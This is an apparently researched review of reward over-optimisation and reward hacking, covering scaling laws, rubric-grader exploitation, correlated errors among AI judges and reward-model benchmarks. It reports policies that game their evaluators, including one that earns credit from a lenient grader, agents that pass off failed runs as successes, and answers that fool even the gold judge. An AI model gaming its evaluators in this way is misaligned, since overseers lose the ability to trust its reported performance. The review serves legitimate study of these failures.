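The penalty is still useful, because a developer wants to stop near the peak. But choosing its strength requires the same information as choosing when to stop. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from where it started. That limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues do not know why.

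A KL budget that suits one method can also be badly wrong for another. PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n*, both to reach its peak gold reward and to decline from it. Best-of-*n* picks from answers sampled from the initial policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of the number of samples. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also change its style in ways that affect neither proxy nor gold reward, which increases KL without adding optimisation. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but later reached a higher gold score.

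### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, even though these do not train a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using three methods: DPO, IPO and SLiC, which stops rewarding further gains on a pair once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Each method has a coefficient that works like the KL penalty, and they tried seven values of it. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset.

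As the constraint weakened and KL grew, win rates rose to a peak and then fell. Under weak constraints, most runs of the largest model reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data and then got worse, so even one full pass would have gone well past the peak. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once. IPO declined less than the other two methods, and with 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

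With only 256 prompts, results from any single checkpoint are weak evidence. The evidence comes from the pattern repeating across sizes, methods and penalties. It also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a different model, Gemma2-2b, using Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise followed by a fall, but don't show which formula describes it better.

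DPO does not query a reward model on unfamiliar answers, but this can still happen because, as Rafailov and colleagues point out, the preference data constrain the policy only weakly. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one won by A and the other by B. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives A and B equally often, whether it gives each half the time or gives each once in a thousand answers and otherwise gives C, which no rater has seen.

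In a toy version of the problem, they trained a small network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. All three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data and tended to lower the probability of the two compared sequences. The unseen sequences that gained probability varied a good deal between repeated runs of DPO.

The usual training statistics are also poor guides to the win rate. DPO's scaled log-ratio serves as an implicit reward, and its accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred answer higher. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relationship with the win rate. IPO seemed to show a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more informative. A developer therefore has to generate answers and have someone judge them to learn whether the peak has passed.

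Length explains at most part of the decline. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's objective. The penalty changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Unlike Gao and colleagues' design, this one took preference labels from people and verdicts from GPT-4, so a falling win rate could partly reflect differences between the labellers' preferences and GPT-4's judgments. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) studies the same family of methods but uses a single gold model for both the labels and the verdicts. This removes the ambiguity but makes the results depend entirely on the gold model.

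### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy drift by at most $K$ nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of the KL budget, as Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve does at first. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, more drift does not increase the gain unless the developer collects more comparisons.

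The theorem concerns a simplified world. There is a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them suitable. The reference policy chooses among the suitable answers without knowing anything about their rewards. Then no policy that uses the comparisons can gain more than

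$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the drift, an inequality from information theory says that a policy $K$ nats from one that chooses blindly can gain at most

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where the two terms are equal and add up to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-*n* with a perfect scorer comes close to this limit. Sixteen samples cost 1.84 nats, for which the bound is 1.92 standard deviations, and the true gain is 1.77.

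The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. They provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Of the compared answers, at most $2pM$ on average suit the prompt. Even a policy that always chose the best of these could do no better than the highest of that many normal draws, which for $N$ draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean.

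Aouad and colleagues describe a policy that gets close to the limit. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks the answers completely. The policy then draws a random group of about $e^K$ suitable answers and gives the highest-ranked one, so its drift stays within budget. Because the method ranks only $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, not $2M$, its gain can fall short of the upper bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ when both budgets are large. The same growth rate holds with noisy Bradley–Terry raters, because each answer is compared with many others and its share of wins still ranks it accurately once there are enough comparisons.

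Because of the logarithm, it takes much more data to allow a little more optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise $\log M$ by $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats. Drawing ten times as many samples in best-of-*n* uses up the same 2.3 nats, so the number of answers worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt. With 30,000 comparisons, the data limit is 6.4 nats and the largest possible gain is 3.6 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is 8.7 nats and the largest possible gain is 4.2 standard deviations, an increase of 17%.

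The theorem limits the benefit of optimisation but doesn't show that optimisation does harm. In the proof, the proxy reward of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward. Raising the KL budget can therefore leave gold reward unchanged but cannot lower it. Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget that grows faster than $\log(pM)$ risks over-optimisation. The evidence for that warning has to come from experiments with ordinary reward models, whose scores are less careful estimates of gold reward.

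### Testing the law

In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 as the gold model and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the proxies. A 4-billion-parameter policy answered 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000, covering all of them. For each trained proxy, the team increased *n* up to 8,192, about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward on the 128 test prompts.

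For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one in $M$. This is strong evidence of diminishing returns over this range. The exact form is less certain, because a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The two forms are hard to tell apart between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, where $\sqrt{\log M}$ plotted against $\log M$ deviates from a straight line by at most about 4% of its range. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, however, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

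The law also held, somewhat less tightly, when the team drew noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones, and the fits explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, compared with the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ now fitted slightly better than its square root. Replacing best-of-*n* with exponential reweighting of the sampled answers, an idealised form of RLHF, made almost no difference.

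The fits cover only the peak gain. Aouad and colleagues plot the full best-of-*n* curves for four dataset sizes, but they do not state whether gold reward falls or levels off after the peak, and they fit no formula to that part. Their experiment therefore gives evidence about how much gain a dataset can support, but little about how much harm is done by optimizing past the peak. It also doesn't test the formula's switch from one limit to the other. If some proxies were still improving at 8,192 samples, their recorded peaks were only the gains reached when the search stopped.

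The experiment also departs from the theorem's assumptions. In the theorem, a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared. None of the test answers appeared in any comparison, so the theorem, taken literally, predicts no gain. The observed gains came from the reward models generalising to new answers, which the theorem represents only through the fraction $p$. Gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed for the four test prompts that the team examined. The law is best treated as a regularity suggested by a simple model and supported by one experimental setup. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences and with policy training as future work.

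### How far to trust the gold model

A gold model is itself a reward model, trained on human choices that it predicts imperfectly. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization*, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, correctly predicted 75.2% of the human choices in its validation data. InstructGPT's reward models were only slightly less accurate at predicting their labellers' choices. These accuracies were measured on ordinary answers, but the experiments rely on the gold model's scores for heavily optimised ones.

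In Gao and colleagues' riddle example, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole from 30,000 candidates. The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. Most people would surely have preferred the sponge, but the pothole counts as the better answer in the experiment because the gold model's scores are the ground truth.

Errors that the proxy and the gold model share are harder to notice. A bias that the raters passed on to both models would raise both scores, as with Bai and colleagues' two reward models. Even without a bias in the labels, two models with the same architecture may misjudge strange answers in the same way. Shared errors make over-optimisation look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 for both the gold model and the proxies, and they name correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer to people. Aouad and colleagues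 reduced the risk of shared errors by taking their gold model and proxies from different model families.

The bias can also run the other way. A gold model may give a low score to an unusual answer that people would like, because the answer resembles nothing in its training data. Gold reward would then start to fall before human approval does. The KL divergence from the initial policy can't reveal this, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* cautions that its KL values do not measure distance from the gold model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues' human labellers also saw quality rise and then fall, so the whole decline is unlikely to be an artefact. But developers can infer little about where human approval would peak from the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks in a simulation.

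Simulated labellers are also easier to learn from than people. The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model were always consistent, and the noise in Aouad and colleagues' experiment was random, so more comparisons average it away. Human raters tend to miss the same things, and more comparisons do not correct that. Extra data and larger reward models helped predict the gold model in these experiments, but some of that benefit may not carry over to human raters.

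Gao and colleagues consider a different omission the main limitation of their work. Their experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that OpenAI trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, which learned only to look as if it was grasping it. A gold-model experiment of this design could not detect such a failure, because the gold score serves as both the rater's opinion and the truth. The policies in Wen and colleagues' study convinced more evaluators without becoming more accurate, and they would have counted as a success if the evaluators' approval had been the gold reward.

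## Training runs scored by more than one AI judge

A gold-model experiment defines one model's scores as the truth. Researchers can instead score the same training run with several evaluators and compare the results. If only the training evaluator's scores rise, the policy has probably learned something peculiar to that evaluator. If all the scores rise, either the answers have improved or the evaluators share a weakness. *Rubric Dropout*, a 2026 paper, scores each checkpoint with two judges from different model families and warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

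### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, with criteria such as listing at least three symptoms of a disease. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the combined weight of those criteria as a share of the rubric's total. In each subject, the team trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same.

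A panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the panel's scores and the training grader's came from the grading, not the questions or criteria.

The team first compared the graders with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model. On medical questions, the weak grader gave credit when the panel did not in 10.3% of its judgements, and withheld credit when the panel gave it in 6.8%. On science questions, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The strong grader wrongly gave credit in about 5% of its judgements in both subjects. Wrongly giving credit matters more in training than wrongly withholding it, because a policy can gain reward by producing more of the answers that are wrongly credited.

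Mahmoud and colleagues compared training checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts. They calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

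| Medical policies | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| New credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | peak 0.293, final 0.277 | peak 0.319, final 0.316 |
| Change in overall quality judged without a rubric (7-point scale) | −2.26 | −0.95 |

Part of the rise from 39% to 65% could occur without any growth in exploitation. Suppose that in every interval the policy gains 63 wrong credits through small changes in wording and loses 63 earlier wrong ones. If it also learns to meet 100 criteria in an early interval, 63 of its 163 new credits (39%) are wrong. If it learns to meet only 34 in a later interval, 63 of 97 (65%) are wrong, though its total number of wrong credits hasn't changed.

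The reward curves are better evidence, because credits that come and go don't raise the total. The weak grader's scores kept rising until about the end of training, while the panel's levelled off, so wrong credits did accumulate. But the policy also made gains on the panel's scores, which rose from 0.246 to a peak of 0.379 for the medical policy trained with the weak grader and were still at 0.360 near the end.

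Results on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, were similar. The policy trained with the weak grader improved until step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list put the loss at 19%. The policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all its gain. Larger policies had the same problem. For those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although they earned higher scores from the panel.

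The panel's advantage over the strong grader is less clear. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had graded, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on fails. The strong grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel rejects a credit that the strong grader gave, the panel may be wrong. The evidence against the weak grader is stronger, although the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained to satisfy a grader.

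The team had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some. In 35%, the grader credited a claim or explanation that the answer only implied or left out. In most of the rest, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic, not that it made the specific claim required. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

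### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect grader would reward only what the rubric lists. To look for damage that rubric scores could not show, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

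The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. On the panel's 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement. This imbalance is understandable, since it is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong.

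The judges without a rubric still had a detailed prompt, which required a score for conciseness and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. It also based the factual correctness score on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long will score lower on this scale even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong.

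The team's analysis of individual claims suggests that this happened. When answers to a prompt met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more wrong claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of wrong claims was no higher (−0.01). Extra errors can still harm a patient who acts on one of them. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred, so the 78.4% measures how these judges applied these instructions, not how often people would have preferred the original model.

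The result was also much weaker on HealthBench's prompts. Where both sets of verdicts had a clear winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, compared with 82% in the main test. Length is a likelier explanation than HealthBench's rubrics, since the trained policy's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original model's on these prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder results to the rubrics, which put more weight on avoiding errors, but the rubrics can't explain this difference because these judges didn't see them and the policy hadn't trained on them.

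The strong grader also reduced this damage. In science, overall quality judged without a rubric fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one. Even so, the science policy trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original model. The team trained each combination of grader and subject only once, so we don't know how much these figures would vary between runs.

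A developer who can't afford a panel could use another check from the same paper. The policy answers each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's best score. It can help a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the rubric defines its target.

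### How much reward hacking would noise produce?

An average over hundreds of prompts can hide failures on a few, so *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compared the answers to each prompt at successive checkpoints. The policies were about the size of the 2019 model GPT-2 and answered prompts from data that Bai and colleagues had collected. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Comparing 64 prompts across 30 pairs of checkpoints gave 1,920 transitions.

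Abahana classified each transition by whether the learned reward and the Anthropic judge's rating rose or fell. A transition counted as reward hacking if the reward rose while the rating fell. Abahana used the OpenAI judge's rating only to flag transitions where the two judges' ratings moved in opposite directions. "Aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty, had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 14.45%.

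Some of the cases look real. Asked about tax software, one policy first named H&R Block and TurboTax. At a later checkpoint it offered "UberTax" and "LyftTax", and its reward rose while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. The rate is harder to interpret. These are the aggressive PPO transitions in which both scores changed:

| | Rating rose | Rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 26 | 37 |
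| Reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If each score had moved up or down at random and independently, each cell would contain about 30 transitions. A chi-squared test gives a 48% chance of departures from those counts at least as large as the ones observed. Ratings fell slightly more often than they rose, and with that taken into account, unrelated scores would still produce about 34 cases of "reward hacking", three fewer than Abahana counted. Reward also fell almost as often as it rose, which one would not expect if the policy had found a way to exploit its reward model.

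Across all training methods, there were 127 cases of reward hacking and 122 of the reverse, in which reward fell and the rating rose. The two scores moved in the same direction 199 times. Opposite movements were therefore somewhat more common than chance would suggest, with p = 0.02 if transitions are treated as independent. This assumption is violated because the same prompts recur and successive transitions share an answer. The excess is about equally large in both directions. A reward model and a judge that scored answers by slightly different criteria would produce this pattern even if training never exploited the difference.

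The same baseline weakens several other findings:

- Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had repeated cases of reward hacking and concludes that failures concentrate on particular prompts. Scattering 127 cases over 64 prompts at random would also give about 38 prompts two or more.
- A statistical model predicted future reward hacking from earlier measurements, ranking a true case above another transition 82% of the time. Its strongest predictor was a high previous rating from the judge, and a low previous reward also counted. After an unusually high rating the next one will tend to be lower, and after an unusually low reward the next will tend to be higher, so chance alone would make these measurements predictive.
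- In 3 of 12 settings, prompt-level comparisons found reward hacking that checkpoint averages had missed. Averages may have hidden real failures there, but they also cancel noise, and any noisy set of transitions will include some in which reward rises and the rating falls.
- Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward lowered the rate of reward hacking to about 11%. Random movement would have given about 12% in the aggressive PPO run. Abahana acknowledges that the confidence intervals for the reduction include zero.

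A developer could measure the noise directly by sampling two answers to each prompt from the same checkpoint and classifying the difference as if the model had been trained between the two. Any reward hacking found this way would be a false alarm. Abahana used one rating per judge, so scoring each answer several times would also help.

The comparison with DPO is even weaker. Abahana counted no reward hacking in 512 transitions from DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which the main results combine. But neither the reward nor the rating changed in 418 of them, most likely because the checkpoints gave identical answers. If so, there was almost no change to classify. Rafailov and colleagues did find over-optimisation when they trained larger models with DPO under weak constraints.

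### Why a panel can be smaller than it looks

Averaging several judges' scores should cancel some of their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows with a short calculation that the amount cancelled depends on whether the judges make the same errors.

Let $e_j$ be judge $j$'s error on an answer, meaning its score minus the answer's true quality. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error combines $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

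$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With positive correlation, the variance never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. The panel is as accurate as

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

judges with independent errors, which is always less than $1/\rho$.

| Correlation between judges' errors | 3 judges count as | 10 judges count as | Upper limit |
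|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.6, a developer who pays for ten judges gets little more than one and a half.

Optimisation makes the remaining error more harmful, because it favours answers that the panel overrates. When the panel picks the answer it scores highest out of $K$, its error on that answer can't exceed its largest error on any of them. If the errors have light tails and variance $v$, the expected overestimate is therefore at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The chosen answer can be worse than the best one available by up to twice this amount on average.

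With three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, $v$ is two-thirds of a single judge's error variance. The limit is then the same for this panel choosing among 1,000 answers as for one judge choosing among 100, so choosing among ten times as many answers cancels the benefit of the two extra judges. The limit does not apply if the errors have heavy tails, like those Kwa and colleagues studied.

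Errors are dangerous when the judges share them and they vary between answers to the same prompt, as when every judge gives extra credit for citations that nobody has checked. An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt does no harm, as with a single reward model.

Developers sometimes treat disagreement among judges as a warning that an answer needs human review. But a shared error cancels when one judge's score is subtracted from another's. Under the same assumptions, the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, is

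$$\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}.$$

For three judges with $\sigma = 1$, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 makes them agree more but makes their average less reliable. Their disagreement falls from 0.67 to 0.07, while the variance of the panel's error rises from 0.33 to 0.93.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring it 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so detecting the error requires outside information, such as a fact check or a human expert's rating.

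A single stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for that information. When it is wrong about an answer, all the other judges appear to have made the same error, even if they were right, so their errors look more correlated than they are. Using two outside checks with unrelated errors avoids this bias, because only the judges' real errors show up consistently against both. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing checks that work in different ways, such as an exact test of correctness and a held-out judge.

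### Do leading judges make the same mistakes?

The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues assembled gives some evidence that the judges' errors were not independent. Each member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Agreement with the experts was lower, and combining the judges did not raise it, although independent errors should have partly cancelled. The panel's unanimous rejections matched the experts' fails with a macro-F1 of 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, while the best single member scored 80.9 and 81.3. The evidence is limited because requiring unanimity is not the same as averaging, and because the team measured agreement among the judges and agreement with the experts on different answers.

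Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested judges on a task with clearer outcomes. AI agents carried out instructions on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently decided whether each of 1,019 runs had succeeded, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The team then asked 27 models that can read images to judge the runs from the record of screenshots, actions and stated reasoning.

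The leading judges did fairly well on the full set, but on 284 difficult runs the best was right less than 70% of the time and the average accuracy was 52%. The judges also tended to err in the same direction, far more often accepting failed runs that the agent claimed to have finished than rejecting successful ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to judges relying more on the agent's account than on the screenshots.

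An agent trained with such a judge could gain reward by describing its failures as successes, whereas leniency that raised every score equally would be harmless. Adding judges with the same tendency gives little protection. If each of three judges accepts a certain kind of false success 60% of the time, a majority vote accepts it 65% of the time when their errors are independent and 60% when they always err together. Voting helps only if most of the judges tend to be right about such cases.

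### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A judge can also influence a policy in ways that a person would not detect by reading the answers. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), small models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge scored the lists. The judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal, such as elephants. The policy never saw the judge's prompt, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

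Kim and Choi compared each policy after 80 steps of GRPO with one trained from the same starting weights using a judge that favoured another animal. They made this comparison for 46 valid combinations of model, animals, list type and method of altering the judge. In 17 of them, the policy's preferences had shifted towards its own judge's animal, by a standard that allows about 5% of such findings to be false. The shift disappeared when they removed only the part of the scores on which the two judges differed.

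The judges' scores passed on their animal preferences to the policy through details that look meaningless. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and to numbers of particular sizes. Learning to write lists of these words and numbers happened to shift the policy's own animal preferences in the same direction.

Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family, though they could have missed a small effect. These judges did change the policy, but they favoured different lists, which did not move the policy's preferences towards the animal. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer with judges that had learned the same preference from different data, so a shared model family is not sufficient for transfer.

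The effects were small, with a typical shift making the judge's animal about 7% more likely relative to the other one. Several established shifts did not change the animals the policy named when asked. The judges also scored each list by how likely they would have been to write it, rather than by giving it a grade. Kim and Choi report that some undesirable dispositions did carry over from judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers into the policies' answers.

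This is not reward hacking, because the policy need not have exploited any error in the judge's scores. But it is a reason to choose a held-out evaluator from a different model family than the training judge, since one from the same family may share the unwanted trait and fail to penalize it. Afrin and Shihab add that AI judges can favour answers from their own model family.

### Testing the judge directly

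A different approach is to change an answer in a way that should not affect its quality and see whether the score changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) alters features such as formatting while checking that the meaning stays the same. If much of a policy's gain depends on those features, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge's scoring.

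On 1,200 examples that people had labelled, the test caught 78.6% of the cases of gaming, and 74.2% of its warnings were correct. The warnings tended to appear before quality declined. The examples covered four language tasks, two sizes of model, two training methods and two judges. The test can only find weaknesses that its alterations expose, so changing the formatting won't reveal that a judge rewards invented statistics.

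Researchers can also plant a weakness in the judge, so they know exactly what the policy should not learn. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents CHERRL, a testbed for this. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training graders, policies began to exploit planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. They exploited the biases most closely tied to the task sooner, and two of the eight not at all. A judge can therefore have a serious weakness that the policy never exploits in a given run, so a run without reward hacking is weak evidence that the judge is sound.

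### When another evaluator confirms the gain

Outside evaluators sometimes also score the trained model higher. The medical policy trained with the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, raised its HealthBench score from 0.214 to 0.316. HealthBench used a different grader, GPT-4.1, and its prompts and rubrics were not used in training, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of GPT-OSS-120B. But HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, so they could miss the same flaws as the training rubrics. Judges without a rubric still preferred the original model on most HealthBench prompts.

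The evaluator used to confirm a gain should have different criteria from the training evaluator, as well as come from a different company. Human raters are a more independent, though imperfect, check on AI judges. When Akter and colleagues used their stress test to correct language models during training, the win rate among human raters rose by 8.3 percentage points.

Agreement from a second AI judge can be misleading even when that judge is strong. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which policies trained with ordinary AI judges learned to exploit them, whatever the judges' size. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the gold judge, so their high scores from the gold judge made the problem look solved. These policies also reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2,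 a benchmark scored by an AI judge.

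## Tests of the evaluators: reward-model benchmarks and AI judges

Developers usually test a reward model or AI judge on stored answers before they train a policy with it, because a full training run is slow and expensive. These tests are good at exposing bad evaluators but much less useful for choosing among good ones. A judge can also agree well with people overall while often picking the wrong answer to individual prompts.

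### From test accuracy to trained policies

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why reward models are hard to evaluate. Developers normally train a reward model because they don't know the true reward, so they have nothing to check its scores against. They can optimise a policy with it and ask people to judge the policy's answers, but the result also depends on the training algorithm and its settings. Training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so the same mistakes tend to occur in both.

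A reward model can be tested on a fixed set of answer pairs, without using it to train a language model. *RewardBench* (2024), the first toolkit of this kind, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked which test results predict what people think of the trained policy. They took nine popular reward models, most of them with high RewardBench scores, and used each to score the same 128,000 answers, sixteen for each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer became the preferred one in a DPO pair, and an answer from a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The nine training runs differed only in the reward model.

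The team then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, alongside three untuned Llama models, and collected 12,190 blind votes. The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216, compared with 1178 for its starting model. On the Arena's usual scale, that difference corresponds to a win rate of about 55% over the starting model. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, but the confidence intervals overlap, so their reward models may have made no difference.

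RewardBench scores would have predicted these results poorly. *Think Twice* (2025) lists RewardBench scores for five of the nine reward models. The middle column below gives those five models' accuracy at predicting Arena votes on hard prompts, taken from the team's own summary, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Accuracy on Arena votes, hard prompts | Arena score of the trained policy |
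|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 56.6% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5% | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 59.3% | 1172 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2% | 61.0% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6% | 62.1% | 1204 |

The correlation between the first and last columns is −0.83, but it depends almost entirely on InternLM2-7B, since the other four policies are within four points of one another. Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation for the top models. These results mean that small differences near the top of RewardBench are useless for choosing a reward model, not that a lower score is an advantage.

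Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 Arena votes was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the policies' Arena scores. It rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

By contrast, how well a reward model ranked twenty language models had almost no correlation with the result. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked them in nearly the same order as people did on hard prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95, although it picked the preferred answer only 56.6% of the time. A slight tendency to favour the better model is enough to rank models correctly after thousands of comparisons, but DPO learns from individual pairs, where this reward model was often wrong.

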